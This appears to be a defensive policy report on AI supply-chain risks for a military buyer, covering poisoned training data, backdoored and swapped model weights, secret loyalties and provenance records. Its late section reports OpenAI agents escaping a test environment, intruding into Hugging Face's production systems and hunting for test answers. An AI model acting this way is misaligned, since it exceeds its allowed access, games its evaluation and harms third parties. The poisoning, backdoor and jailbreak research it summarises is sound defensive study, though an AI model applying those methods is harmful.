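**Review by more than one person** could have helped in two of the cases. Stolen credentials alone would not have been enough to publish the malicious LiteLLM releases if PyPI had required a second person to approve each one, as it now recommends. A second maintainer of XZ Utils might have questioned the unreadable test files or the extra material in the archive, but only if that person was independent and had time to look. The accounts that pressed Collin to share control probably belonged to the operation behind the backdoor. Reviewing Orion's source would not have revealed the tampering,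 because the stored source was clean.

**Staged updates** limit how many machines receive a new version before anyone can find a problem with it. A supplier can send it to a few customers first, or a customer can wait before installing it. A malicious update could spread as fast as CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in little more than an hour. CrowdStrike afterwards adopted staged releases for some of its updates.

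A customer who waited one week before installing M.E.Doc updates would have been running a clean version on 27 June 2017, because the altered one was only five days old. ESET suggests that a clean update had limited an earlier ransomware attack by chance in May, because the attackers launched it one day after the update replaced their backdoor. PyPI gives three days as an example of a waiting period, which would have been more than enough for LiteLLM. Linux developers try new software in test versions first, which kept the XZ backdoor out of stable systems. A customer would have had to wait more than eight months to avoid the SolarWinds compromise.

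Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. NotPetya spread inside networks partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March 2017, so companies that had put off that update were more vulnerable. PyPI therefore advises users to watch for known flaws and let urgent fixes skip the waiting period.

| Defence | NotPetya | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
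| Separated build systems | Unclear | Probably, if they compared results | No | Yes |
| Independent rebuild from source | Probably | Yes | Yes, from the public repository | Yes |
| Second person's approval | Unclear | No | Possibly | Yes, if required for publishing |
| Waiting before installation | Yes, with one week | No | Yes, for users of stable versions | Yes, with one day |

Waiting to install a new version works only if someone else examines that version in the meantime. It would therefore protect the army from a bad release of a public library, but not from an altered program that the contractor builds for the army alone. An independent rebuild is the better check for that program.

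### Training and serving libraries

The reconnaissance model depends on some public libraries for training and others for running. Attackers have compromised libraries of both kinds. Smith and Ingram explain that, in the 2022 PyTorch case, the standard installer installed the malicious package from the public registry instead of the genuine component of the same name. They also describe build system errors in TensorFlow, another training library, that would have let an attacker publish malicious releases. Researchers reported the errors, and TensorFlow's developers have addressed many of them.

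Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images, is a closer match to the invented case. In December 2024 attackers published versions of it that secretly mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. The same access could have let the attackers change which objects the software reported.

The contractor can reduce the risk with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of each package. PyPI warns that listing versions without hashes gives less protection. The army can go further by keeping its own store of approved packages and blocking installation from anywhere else. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were unaffected because it fixed the version of everything in it.

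A library update can also change a model's output without changing its weights. If a new version shrinks pictures slightly differently, the detector may miss small vehicles. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that AI systems tend to get worse silently instead of crashing, and that their parts depend on one another in ways that no installer records. The army's testers should therefore run the same pictures through the model before and after every software update, even when the hash of the weights has not changed.

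### Agent tools

AI agents use programs called tools to search files, run code or reach other services, and these tools can install packages that nobody chose. The FutureSearch engineer's main project was safe because it was set to use a specific older version of LiteLLM. But his code editor automatically started a separate tool, which installed 77 packages, including the newest, altered version of LiteLLM. Reopening the editor later triggered the malicious package again.

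An army that uses agents should fix the versions and check the hashes of the agents' tools, just as it should for its main software. It should also stop tools from fetching packages on any machine that holds classified data, model weights or publishing credentials. Security scanners need the same controls, since the attackers got into LiteLLM through a compromised scanner.

### Hosted models

A rented model can change a great deal without the customer downloading anything. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's score at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the model, but customers would receive a malicious change in the same way.

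When a model runs on someone else's machine, the army has nothing to rebuild and cannot delay an update, so the contract has to provide the protection. It can require a fixed, dated version of the model, notice before any change, and a period in which the old version remains available while the army tests the new one. Staff can also send the model the same private set of questions every day and investigate if the answers change. This will reveal broad changes but probably not a backdoor.

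### From software to training data

The LiteLLM compromise also reached Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

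These reports describe theft and don't mention any changes to Mercor's data. But an intruder who can copy a dataset may also be able to edit it. If the reconnaissance contractor's labelling company suffered such a breach, the army should ask for pre-intrusion hashes of the pictures and labels and check the training files against them.

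## Poisoned training data

Someone who edits a training set can change what a model learns without touching its software. Many people can do this without breaking into any system, because they write, photograph or label the data. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with the FBI and allied cyber security centres, therefore treats data as part of the AI supply chain and warns buyers not to assume that web-scale collections are clean.

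### Where the data comes from

| Source | Who can add to it or change it | What the army can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | A list of sites and collection dates |
| Public code | Contributors, and anyone who takes over their accounts | The exact versions collected |
| Purchased imagery | The seller, its subcontractors, and whoever controls the scene | Original files with time, place and sensor |
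| Labels | The labelling contractor's staff | A second set of labels from another team |
| User feedback | Every user, and anyone using a stolen account | A log of who submitted and approved each correction |
| Text written by other models | The developers of those models, and anyone who has altered them | The name and version of each model |

Web text is the hardest to control, because the owner of a page does not write everything on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They simulated adding text to the comments in archived copies and ran the pages through a published data-cleaning process. They estimated that 0.13% of pages could carry such text into a training set, which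 is about twice Wikipedia's share (0.067%) of the documents in the collection they used for comparison. The estimate covers one cleaning process, and the researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection might have stopped them. Advertisements, which also place outsiders' words on a page, did not get through, because the crawler does not save them as text.

Some image collections list web addresses instead of storing the pictures, so anyone who later gains control of an address can change what developers download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites research that put the cost of changing 0.01% of one such collection, LAION-400M, at about $60.

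The last two sources in the table are easy to overlook. Analysts become data suppliers when the contractor retrains the reconnaissance model on their corrections. Under the NSA guidance, this feedback needs the same protection as the original training data. Developers also train models on text generated by other models, and in the *Phantom Transfer* (2026) experiments, a planted behaviour passed from one model to another through such text.

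### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the poisoned share of the training data. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities. Researchers used to describe poisoning by that share. If success depended on it, large models would be fairly safe, because an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount of text.

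The researchers trained language models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model normally received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also gave some of the smaller models half or double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

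The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

The poisoned models produced gibberish after a particular phrase and wrote normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. In a second experiment, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. The number of poisoned documents again mattered much more than their share of the training data, and the same was true in the fine-tuning tests. A likely reason is that larger models read more clean text but need fewer examples to learn something.

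These findings leave many questions open. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pre-training. They did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In the German experiment, further clean training slowly weakened the effect. The team did not try to make a model take harmful actions. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so the figure of 250 does not include any that a developer's collection process would have missed or removed.

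They also did not train any model larger than 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. That may be right, but it extrapolates beyond the sizes tested. Applying the result to the reconnaissance model extrapolates even further, because that model learns from images rather than text.

### What other experiments add

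Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on the same sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% (100 examples) were harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. The evidence on hidden, triggered behaviour was suggestive but inconclusive. Because every set was the same size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share, and it did not involve pre-training. Even with these limits, the results give buyers no reason to think that larger models are safer.

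In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted behaviour survives later training and whether it can be an action, two of the questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned only the pre-training data of models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the planted command on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The success rate rose with model size. Poisoned and clean models showed no meaningful difference on ordinary capability tests.

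Those rates required about half a million poisoned documents. When the team cut the number to 2,500, ten times the figure from Souly and colleagues, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That result came from a single run with the weaker kind of trigger. The planted command was also always the same, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings. The evidence does not support 250 documents as the amount needed to subvert a military agent. However, the experiments show that a developer cannot count on clean later training to remove behaviour planted during pre-training.

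By contrast, the effect faded with later training in experiments by Graf and colleagues, who trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. Before later training, models given the highest dose of this text chose the favoured company 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. Afterwards, the gap was 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest. Later training may overwrite an opinion more easily than a response to a rare trigger, because it contains many ordinary questions and almost certainly no triggers, but neither team tested this explanation.

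The share of poisoned text does matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ roughly followed the formula

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with the model's size and the stage of training, so the formula does not provide a safe limit that a buyer could write into a contract. It does suggest that sabotage and subversion call for different checks. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to corrupt a noticeable part of the data, while one who wants a narrow hidden behaviour may need only a small number of documents.

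### What a spot check can find

Suppose a developer has collected 100 million documents, 250 of which are bad, and inspectors read 100,000 chosen at random. They are reading one document in every thousand, so on average they will meet

250 × 0.001 = 0.25 bad documents.

The chance of missing all 250 is about 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%. The inspectors therefore have about a 22% chance of seeing even one.

If the inspectors recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read, their chance of finding one falls to about 12%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, whether or not they recognise it, they would need to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person roughly 11 years. Automated screening is faster, but its designers have to know what to look for.

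The same spot check detects widespread corruption well. If 0.1% of the documents were bad, the inspectors would expect to see about 100 of them. A random sample is therefore a sensible test of a dataset's general quality, but very weak evidence that it contains no backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single organisation can practically vet the public data and models it depends on.

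Small datasets can be checked in full. If the reconnaissance contractor fine-tunes on 20,000 pictures, one person can look at all of them in about two months. The army should insist on a complete check, preferably by people who did not label the pictures.

### Reports from outside the laboratory

The best-known claim that a released language model was poisoned concerns DeepSeek R1. It comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post on the website of 0DIN, a programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI models. Pliny publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety limits. The post describes a short prompt that mentioned Pliny by name and got R1 to drop its limits, apparently without web access. *Poison in the Pipeline* concludes that DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public code repository, which held jailbreaks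 for more than 25 models.

This is plausible, since developers do train on public code, but the evidence is weak. The post contains no examination of DeepSeek's training data and no comparison with a similar model trained without the repository. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news articles or social media. It might also have obeyed a similar prompt that named nobody. One of the two authors owns the repository and stood to gain reputation from the claim. Even if R1 did learn from the repository, that would not show that anyone put the text there to alter DeepSeek's model.

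Banerjee and Aarne present the episode as an established attack, but the only source they cite for it is the 0DIN post, so their account adds no independent evidence. The claim remains unconfirmed. DeepSeek could test it by searching its training data for the repository and retraining a small model with the repository removed.

Odd behaviour can also have a simpler cause, such as the developer's own policies. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes tests in which R1 planned an answer to a politically sensitive programming request and then refused to give it, which the researchers attributed to built-in censorship. A tester who finds a strange refusal should consider such policies before suspecting an outside attacker.

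Official warnings add little detail. The allied guidance published as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* repeats a statement from earlier joint reporting that adversaries already poison training data. There is better evidence that people in military circles are considering such operations. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law institute at the US Military Academy, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data. This is one writer's proposal, not evidence of an operation, but a defence ministry should assume that other countries have had the same idea.

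### What is different about military data

Jennifer Swanson, a US Army official, said she worried less about chatbots than about the algorithms soldiers will use for battlefield decisions, according to Breaking Defense. These algorithms often learn from small, specialised datasets, which are easier to poison in some ways and harder in others.

The most relevant experiment comes from *AutoDetect*, a paper by researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They assembled a small set of pictures of military and civilian vehicles and planted a backdoor in detectors trained on it. The attack could succeed, but only when they poisoned a substantial part of the data, and they questioned whether it would be practical. This is reassuring compared with the 250-document result, although the two are hard to compare because that result concerns very large collections of text rather than small image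 sets. The researchers also warn that their dataset was too limited to settle the risk.

An army may have only one supplier with pictures of a particular vehicle in snow. If those pictures are wrong, nothing else in the training set will correct them. Accidental gaps in the data also cause problems. Reese and colleagues found that models develop weaknesses resembling backdoors by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A detector that has seen a certain tank only on one test range may learn to recognise the range instead of the tank.

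A reconnaissance model's training data shows the enemy's equipment, and the enemy decides how to paint it, where to park it and when to display a decoy. If the army retrains the model each month on recent drone footage, the enemy has some influence over the training data without access to any computer. A web company's data, by contrast, comes mostly from people who have never heard of its model. If an analyst mistakes a convincing decoy for a tank and labels it as one, the model will learn the error. An article on The Forge, an Australian Defence website, lists sensors, communication links, and the places where staff store and label data among the possible targets.

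The army can reduce this influence by keeping recent footage out of the training data until another source, such as radar or a later ground inspection, has confirmed what it shows. It should also keep a fixed set of older, confirmed pictures and test every retrained model on them. A sudden fall in the score would suggest that the model had learned something wrong from the new footage.

**Secrecy.** Classifying a dataset makes it harder for outsiders to poison, because they do not know what it contains or how the contractor selects from it. But classification does not stop an insider, and it also shuts out the kind of curious strangers who exposed the XZ Utils and LiteLLM compromises. An army can replace some of that scrutiny by giving a second security-cleared team, from another organisation, the time and authority to look for problems.

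### Defences before training begins

Choosing **trusted sources** reduces the number of people who can add to the data. The NSA guidance recommends authoritative sources and advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, an honest supplier can sign it without having noticed a problem. Buyers can learn more by asking who collected the data, who could edit it, and whether it includes pages where anyone can comment. Graf and colleagues suggest giving such pages less weight, or filtering the comments separately from the rest of the page.

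A **frozen copy** protects data after collection. The contractor downloads everything once, computes a hash of each file, has a responsible person sign the list, and trains only from that copy. If someone changes the pictures behind a web address between approval and training, or edits the files during a breach like the one at Mercor, the hashes will not match. The NSA guidance says staff who resize or crop a picture for permanent use should store the result as a new entry and document the change. If a supplier is later found to be compromised, investigators can search the exact data the model learned from, provided that the contractor recorded where each file came from.

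NCSC-NZ points out that hashes cannot reveal changes made before the source published the data. The same limit applies to model files.

Filtering removes duplicates, spam, broken files and many crude attempts at poisoning, so every developer should do it. But it has missed some poisoned data in published tests, including those in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). It can also discard good data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures that suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations but also flagged innocent examples in clean collections. Losing a few million pictures matters little to a web company with a billion, but losing even a few is serious for an army with only 40 pictures of a new vehicle, and those are the pictures most likely to look unusual to a filter. A person should therefore review whatever the filter rejects from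 a small military set.

**Duplicate sources** can help the army detect a backdoor that nobody knew to test for. The NCSC-NZ guidance suggests training separate models on different datasets and investigating when their outputs differ. For the reconnaissance system, the contractor could train one detector on one supplier's pictures and a second on another's, with different teams labelling each set. If only one dataset contains a backdoor, the two detectors will probably disagree when the trigger appears.

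This roughly doubles the cost of data and training, and it works only if the sources are really separate. Two suppliers may resell the same satellite images, use the same labelling company, or start from the same open-weight base model. The army should ask about all three before paying for the second dataset. If it cannot afford two full systems, it can buy a second source only for the vehicles and conditions where a missed detection would do the most harm.

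## Altered weights and fine-tuning

Weights can be compromised even when the training data is clean. An attacker can bundle malicious code with the finished weights, replace them, or alter them during fine-tuning. The army also rarely sees the data used to train a base model, so the weights it starts from may already contain hidden behaviour. Each route requires different access and leaves different evidence.

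| Pathway | Access the attacker needs | Evidence it leaves | Check most likely to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malicious code in a model file | An account on a public repository, or a place in the delivery chain | The code itself, and unexpected programs or connections when the file loads | Scanning the file and loading it first on an isolated machine |
| A sound model swapped for another | Permission to write where the file is stored, or a convincing imitation of the developer's name | A different hash, and entries in the storage logs | Comparing the hash with one obtained separately |
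| Hidden behaviour in the base model | A role in the developer's training, or influence over its data | Possibly training examples and records, which the developer holds | Reviewing those records and testing the model's behaviour |
| Hidden behaviour added by fine-tuning or an add-on | A role at the contractor, at its data suppliers or with the add-on's author | Fine-tuning data and logs, and differences from the base model | Repeating the fine-tuning independently and comparing the results |

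### Malicious code in model files

Some model file formats can hold code as well as weights, and a program that opens such a file runs the code. The file can therefore be harmful even if the weights are sound. An attacker needs only an account on a public repository and someone willing to download the file.

In February 2024, the software company JFrog reported about a hundred hostile models on Hugging Face. One gave an outsider control of any machine that loaded it, although JFrog thought a researcher might have made it. A year later, the security company ReversingLabs found two more hostile models, which Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. Hugging Face removed them within a day of learning about them.

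A buyer can avoid most of the risk of malicious code hidden in a weights file by accepting only formats that cannot hold executable code, such as safetensors. Some models also need separate code to load them, but reviewers can read that code like any other program.

Extensions for AI agents can also carry malicious code. SecuriTricks' *Poisoning the well* (2026), a short summary of other people's research, reports more than 575 malicious extensions for the agent system OpenClaw, all from 13 developer accounts. Some of the extensions posed as useful tools and instructed users to run harmful commands. An army that bans unsafe model formats but lets staff install agent extensions freely is therefore still exposed to a similar attack.

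### Swapped models

In a swap, the file contains only weights, but they are not the ones the user intended to download. The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023. It altered an open-weight language model to give a false answer about one historical event, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the real developer's. On a standard benchmark, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. A user who chose the model by its name and score would have had no reason to suspect it.

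An attacker with the right credentials can change a model in its official repository instead of publishing a copy under a false name. In December 2023 the security company Lasso reported finding more than 1,600 valid Hugging Face access tokens in public code. Some allowed changes to the official repositories of widely used models, including Meta's Llama 2. Lasso notified the owners, and no one is known to have used the tokens to replace a model.

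Comparing hashes works very well here if the reference hash comes by a separate route. Someone who can replace a file on a web page can probably replace the hash listed beside it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each saved version during training, which would let a buyer verify the file without trusting the repository. The army should also record the exact version it approved, since a repository can serve a newer file under the same name.

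An attacker can also swap the weights after acceptance, on the army's own storage, so the ground station should check the hash each time it loads the model.

### Hidden behaviour in the base model

Checking a model's hash does not help if the genuine model already has a backdoor. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University showed in *BadNets* (2017) that such a backdoor can survive when someone else retrains the model. They trained an image model to recognise American road signs correctly unless a sign carried a particular mark, then retrained it on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting buyer might. The retrained model worked normally on ordinary signs, but its accuracy fell by about 25% on average when the mark was present.

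A contractor's staff could honestly fine-tune a reconnaissance model on clean pictures of tanks and still deliver a backdoor that someone else had planted in it. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that some hidden behaviour in language models also persists through safety training.

Other planted behaviour fades, as some of the poisoning experiments showed, but the army cannot know in advance how long a backdoor will last. According to Reese and colleagues, even defenders who find one cannot be certain of removing it completely without damaging the model's normal performance. Replacing the base model is the safer response.

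The developer holds most of the evidence about a base model. Banerjee and Aarne call for particular scrutiny of executives at AI companies, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers may have less authority but more direct access to the data and weights. When an army asks a developer who could change a training run, it should therefore expect the answer to include senior managers and ask who reviews their access.

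### Fine-tuning and add-ons

A dishonest engineer at the contractor would be better placed to corrupt the model than an outsider who poisons web data. The engineer knows what the army will use the model for, chooses the pictures, and may know how the army will test the result. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet data for the later stages of training less strictly than web data, because they worry more about outsiders than about their own staff.

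But fine-tuning also gives the buyer the most to examine. Besides checking every picture, the army can ask the contractor for the base model, the pictures and the training settings, then have its own staff repeat the fine-tuning. The two sets of weights will not be identical, but the detectors should behave alike. If one consistently misses a type of vehicle that the other finds, the difference needs an explanation. Repeating the fine-tuning costs far less than repeating the pre-training, and it protects against a contractor that changed something other than the data it handed over. It does not protect against bad data, because both detectors will learn the same thing from it.

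Many developers distribute the results of fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software applies on top of the base model. An adapter can change how the system behaves without changing the base model's file, so the file's hash still matches. Approval should therefore cover the base model and its adapters together, with a hash for each.

Contractors also compress weights so that a model will run on smaller hardware. This is normal, but it changes the file and can change the model's output. The army has to test the compressed version that the ground station will run and ask for a record of how it was compressed.

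Classifiers that screen a model's requests and answers for danger need the same treatment as the model itself. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 32 altered examples were enough to put a backdoor into such a classifier. The altered classifier remained nearly as robust as before, so ordinary red-teaming could have missed the change. An army that buys a model and its monitoring from the same company depends on that company for both the system and the check on it.

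### Models trained on other models' outputs

A teacher model writes or labels the training data for another model, called the student. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a teacher favour a particular animal in its answers, then had it produce lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists came to favour the same animal, although the lists contained no reference to it. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model.

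The *Phantom Transfer* experiments of 2026 extended this to deliberate poisoning. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a model used as a filter failed to remove the planted examples even after being told how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. They also cite work showing that a model can learn both a trigger and the hidden behaviour by generalising from training data that contains neither.

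These are laboratory results, and nobody has publicly traced a fault in a military model to its teacher, but they show that reading every training example is not always enough to catch such a fault. The contractor should name each model that wrote or labelled data for the reconnaissance detector, and the army should check those models as it would any other supplier's product. If the army cannot check them, people can relabel the pictures.

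### Secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues use the term secret loyalty more broadly than Banerjee and Aarne. For them, it covers any case in which someone has deliberately made a model advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or check the model. They call that actor the principal, which could be a state, a company or one executive.

Secret loyalties vary in how many circumstances activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects. A model with a broad secret loyalty, the triggerless kind that Banerjee and Aarne describe, would look for chances to help its principal in every task and choose whatever action suited the situation. If such a model summarised intelligence reports, it might slightly underestimate one country's forces in hundreds of summaries, and no single summary would look wrong enough to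 investigate.

#### What researchers have demonstrated

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, created the first narrow secret loyalties. By their definition, a model has such a loyalty if it is measurably more likely than the unaltered model to produce outputs that favour the principal, but only under a particular condition. A tester can measure this without making any claim about what the model feels or intends.

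Researchers fine-tuned open-weight language models of three sizes, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician when a conversation met a set condition. Each model did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. Another model scored the conversations. In a sample of 50, it disagreed with human judges on five, each time marking favouritism where the humans saw none, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

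Auditors who questioned the finished models detected nothing unless they knew whom the models favoured, though checks of the training data did better. The models' loyalty depended on a condition, which makes it closer to a backdoor than to constant scheming. It was also harder to produce than an ordinary backdoor. The one that the researchers trained for comparison worked nearly every time and needed much less training.

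In July 2025 users found a related behaviour, apparently accidental, in Grok 4, a model released by Elon Musk's company xAI. The model looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended. The case shows that undisclosed favouritism can reach the public in a major product, but it is not evidence that anyone planted it.

#### What remains a forecast

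No published experiment has produced a broad secret loyalty in an AI model. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, predicts that secretly loyal models could pass their loyalty to later models until armed forces deploy one. The report says models will probably be tested carefully before military use, but that testers could find a secret loyalty very hard to detect.

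*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, gives three conditions that must hold before such AIs pose a serious risk. The attacker's training must produce the intended loyalty rather than broader misbehaviour that gives it away. The model must be able to hide the loyalty from its developer. It must also be capable enough, and used in important enough places, to do serious harm. The essay argues that the first condition is met or nearly met, the second is uncertain, and the third is likely to be met once AI can train its own successors. It predicts a serious risk within a few years.

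The evidence for the first condition is thin because it comes from small models and narrow loyalties. The third is more plausible because armed forces are adopting these models so quickly. For decisions now about whether to accept a model, there is better evidence for the threat of a backdoor than for that of a secret loyalty. An army that plans to use and regularly update a language model for several years should still limit what any one model can do by itself, in case it has a secret loyalty.

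### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The company reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they escaped the test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

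According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also found credentials belonging to 14 users with write access to the platform. Such credentials normally let their holder replace files in that user's repositories, which is the access needed to swap a model.

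There is no evidence that the agents altered any hosted model. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its own published software was clean. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The company found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

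*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog's analysis of these accounts, distinguishes permission to change something from actually changing it. The agents obtained write permission to some of Hugging Face's source code, but the company found no unauthorised change that had shipped to users.

These findings come mainly from Hugging Face, and SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* noted in July that nobody had independently confirmed them. Outside specialists helped Hugging Face and OpenAI investigate, and CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its account of what the agents did on both networks. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page review, but it covered only 7 to 13 July and focused on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*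 (2026). None of this work independently checked the millions of models on Hugging Face's site.

Even so, tampering is unlikely, because an altered model would not have helped the agents pass their test. An intruder with the same access but a different aim could have tried to swap the model.

An army that downloaded a model in that period can check whether its copy was altered by comparing the hash with that of an older copy or one obtained directly from the developer. The older copy should predate 13 May, because OpenAI found that its agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month, in activity it does not connect with the July intrusion.

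The agents entered through datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run code. Staff should therefore first open a downloaded dataset on an isolated machine, as they would a model file.

### Closed, open-weight or state-trained

| Pathway | Closed model from a vendor | Open-weight model run in-house | Model trained by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | Not a risk to the army's machines if the vendor hosts the model | A risk, but a weights-only format removes most of it | Mostly limited to insiders |
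| Swap | The vendor can replace a hosted model at any time | Staff can detect it by checking the hash | Mostly limited to insiders, and detectable by hash |
| Hidden behaviour in the base model | Possible, and only people the vendor admits can examine the weights | Possible, but anyone can examine the weights | Possible through insiders, public data or teacher models |
| Fine-tuning and add-ons | The vendor's staff usually control or host the process | The army can do the work itself, but staff may download unsafe add-ons | The state's own staff and contractors control it |

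A closed model from a leading vendor may be the most capable, and the vendor may guard its systems better than a small defence ministry could. If the vendor also hosts the model, the army has to trust the vendor along every pathway except the first. Keeping a fixed copy on the army's own network, as in the arrangement Anthropic described in court, prevents the model from being swapped unnoticed after delivery, but the army still cannot see how the vendor trained it.

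Running an open-weight model in-house gives the army control over versions and fine-tuning. It also keeps sensitive data on the army's machines and avoids refusals by a remote service. Hugging Face needed both of these last two advantages during the July intrusion. Its staff first tried to analyse the agents' commands with commercial models, but the vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because they resembled an attack. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. They now advise defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

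GLM-5.2 comes from a Chinese developer, so an American military contractor might not have been allowed to use it. That is a reason to choose the emergency model in advance. Another disadvantage of open weights is that an enemy can download the same model and study its weaknesses at leisure.

If a state trains its own model, no foreign company can alter or withdraw it. But the developers will probably still use public data, public software libraries and foreign chips, and fewer outsiders will examine the model. State training also gives the state's own officials an opportunity to make the model secretly loyal to them. The 2026 essay on secretly loyal AI lists senior officials in the United States and allied governments among those a model might secretly serve. Kwon and colleagues want restrictions on access to training systems to apply to executives. In a state programme, these restrictions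 should also apply to ministers and generals.

For the reconnaissance model, the best of these choices is for the army's own staff to fine-tune an open-weight base, unless a small detector trained entirely on the army's pictures performs well enough. With in-house fine-tuning, the base model is the main untrusted part, and the army can compare two unrelated bases. For language models, the gap in capability may justify buying from a vendor. The army should then insist on a fixed copy and keep a second model from an unrelated supplier.

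The second model can also check the first, as with the two detectors trained on separate data. A secret loyalty in one company's model probably would not appear in another's, according to the same essay. This protection fails if one attacker reaches both suppliers, or if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can judge its work. The second outcome is more likely than not, according to the essay. Cross-checking is also weaker if one supplier trained its model on the other's outputs. The army can find this out only if both suppliers record where their training data came from.

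## Provenance: recording where a model came from

If someone discovers that a public dataset is poisoned, an army has to work out which of its models were trained on it. Once training is over, the army can do this only from the provenance record.

Developers of image generators faced this problem in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but according to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list those models because no software linked the dataset to everything developers had built from it.

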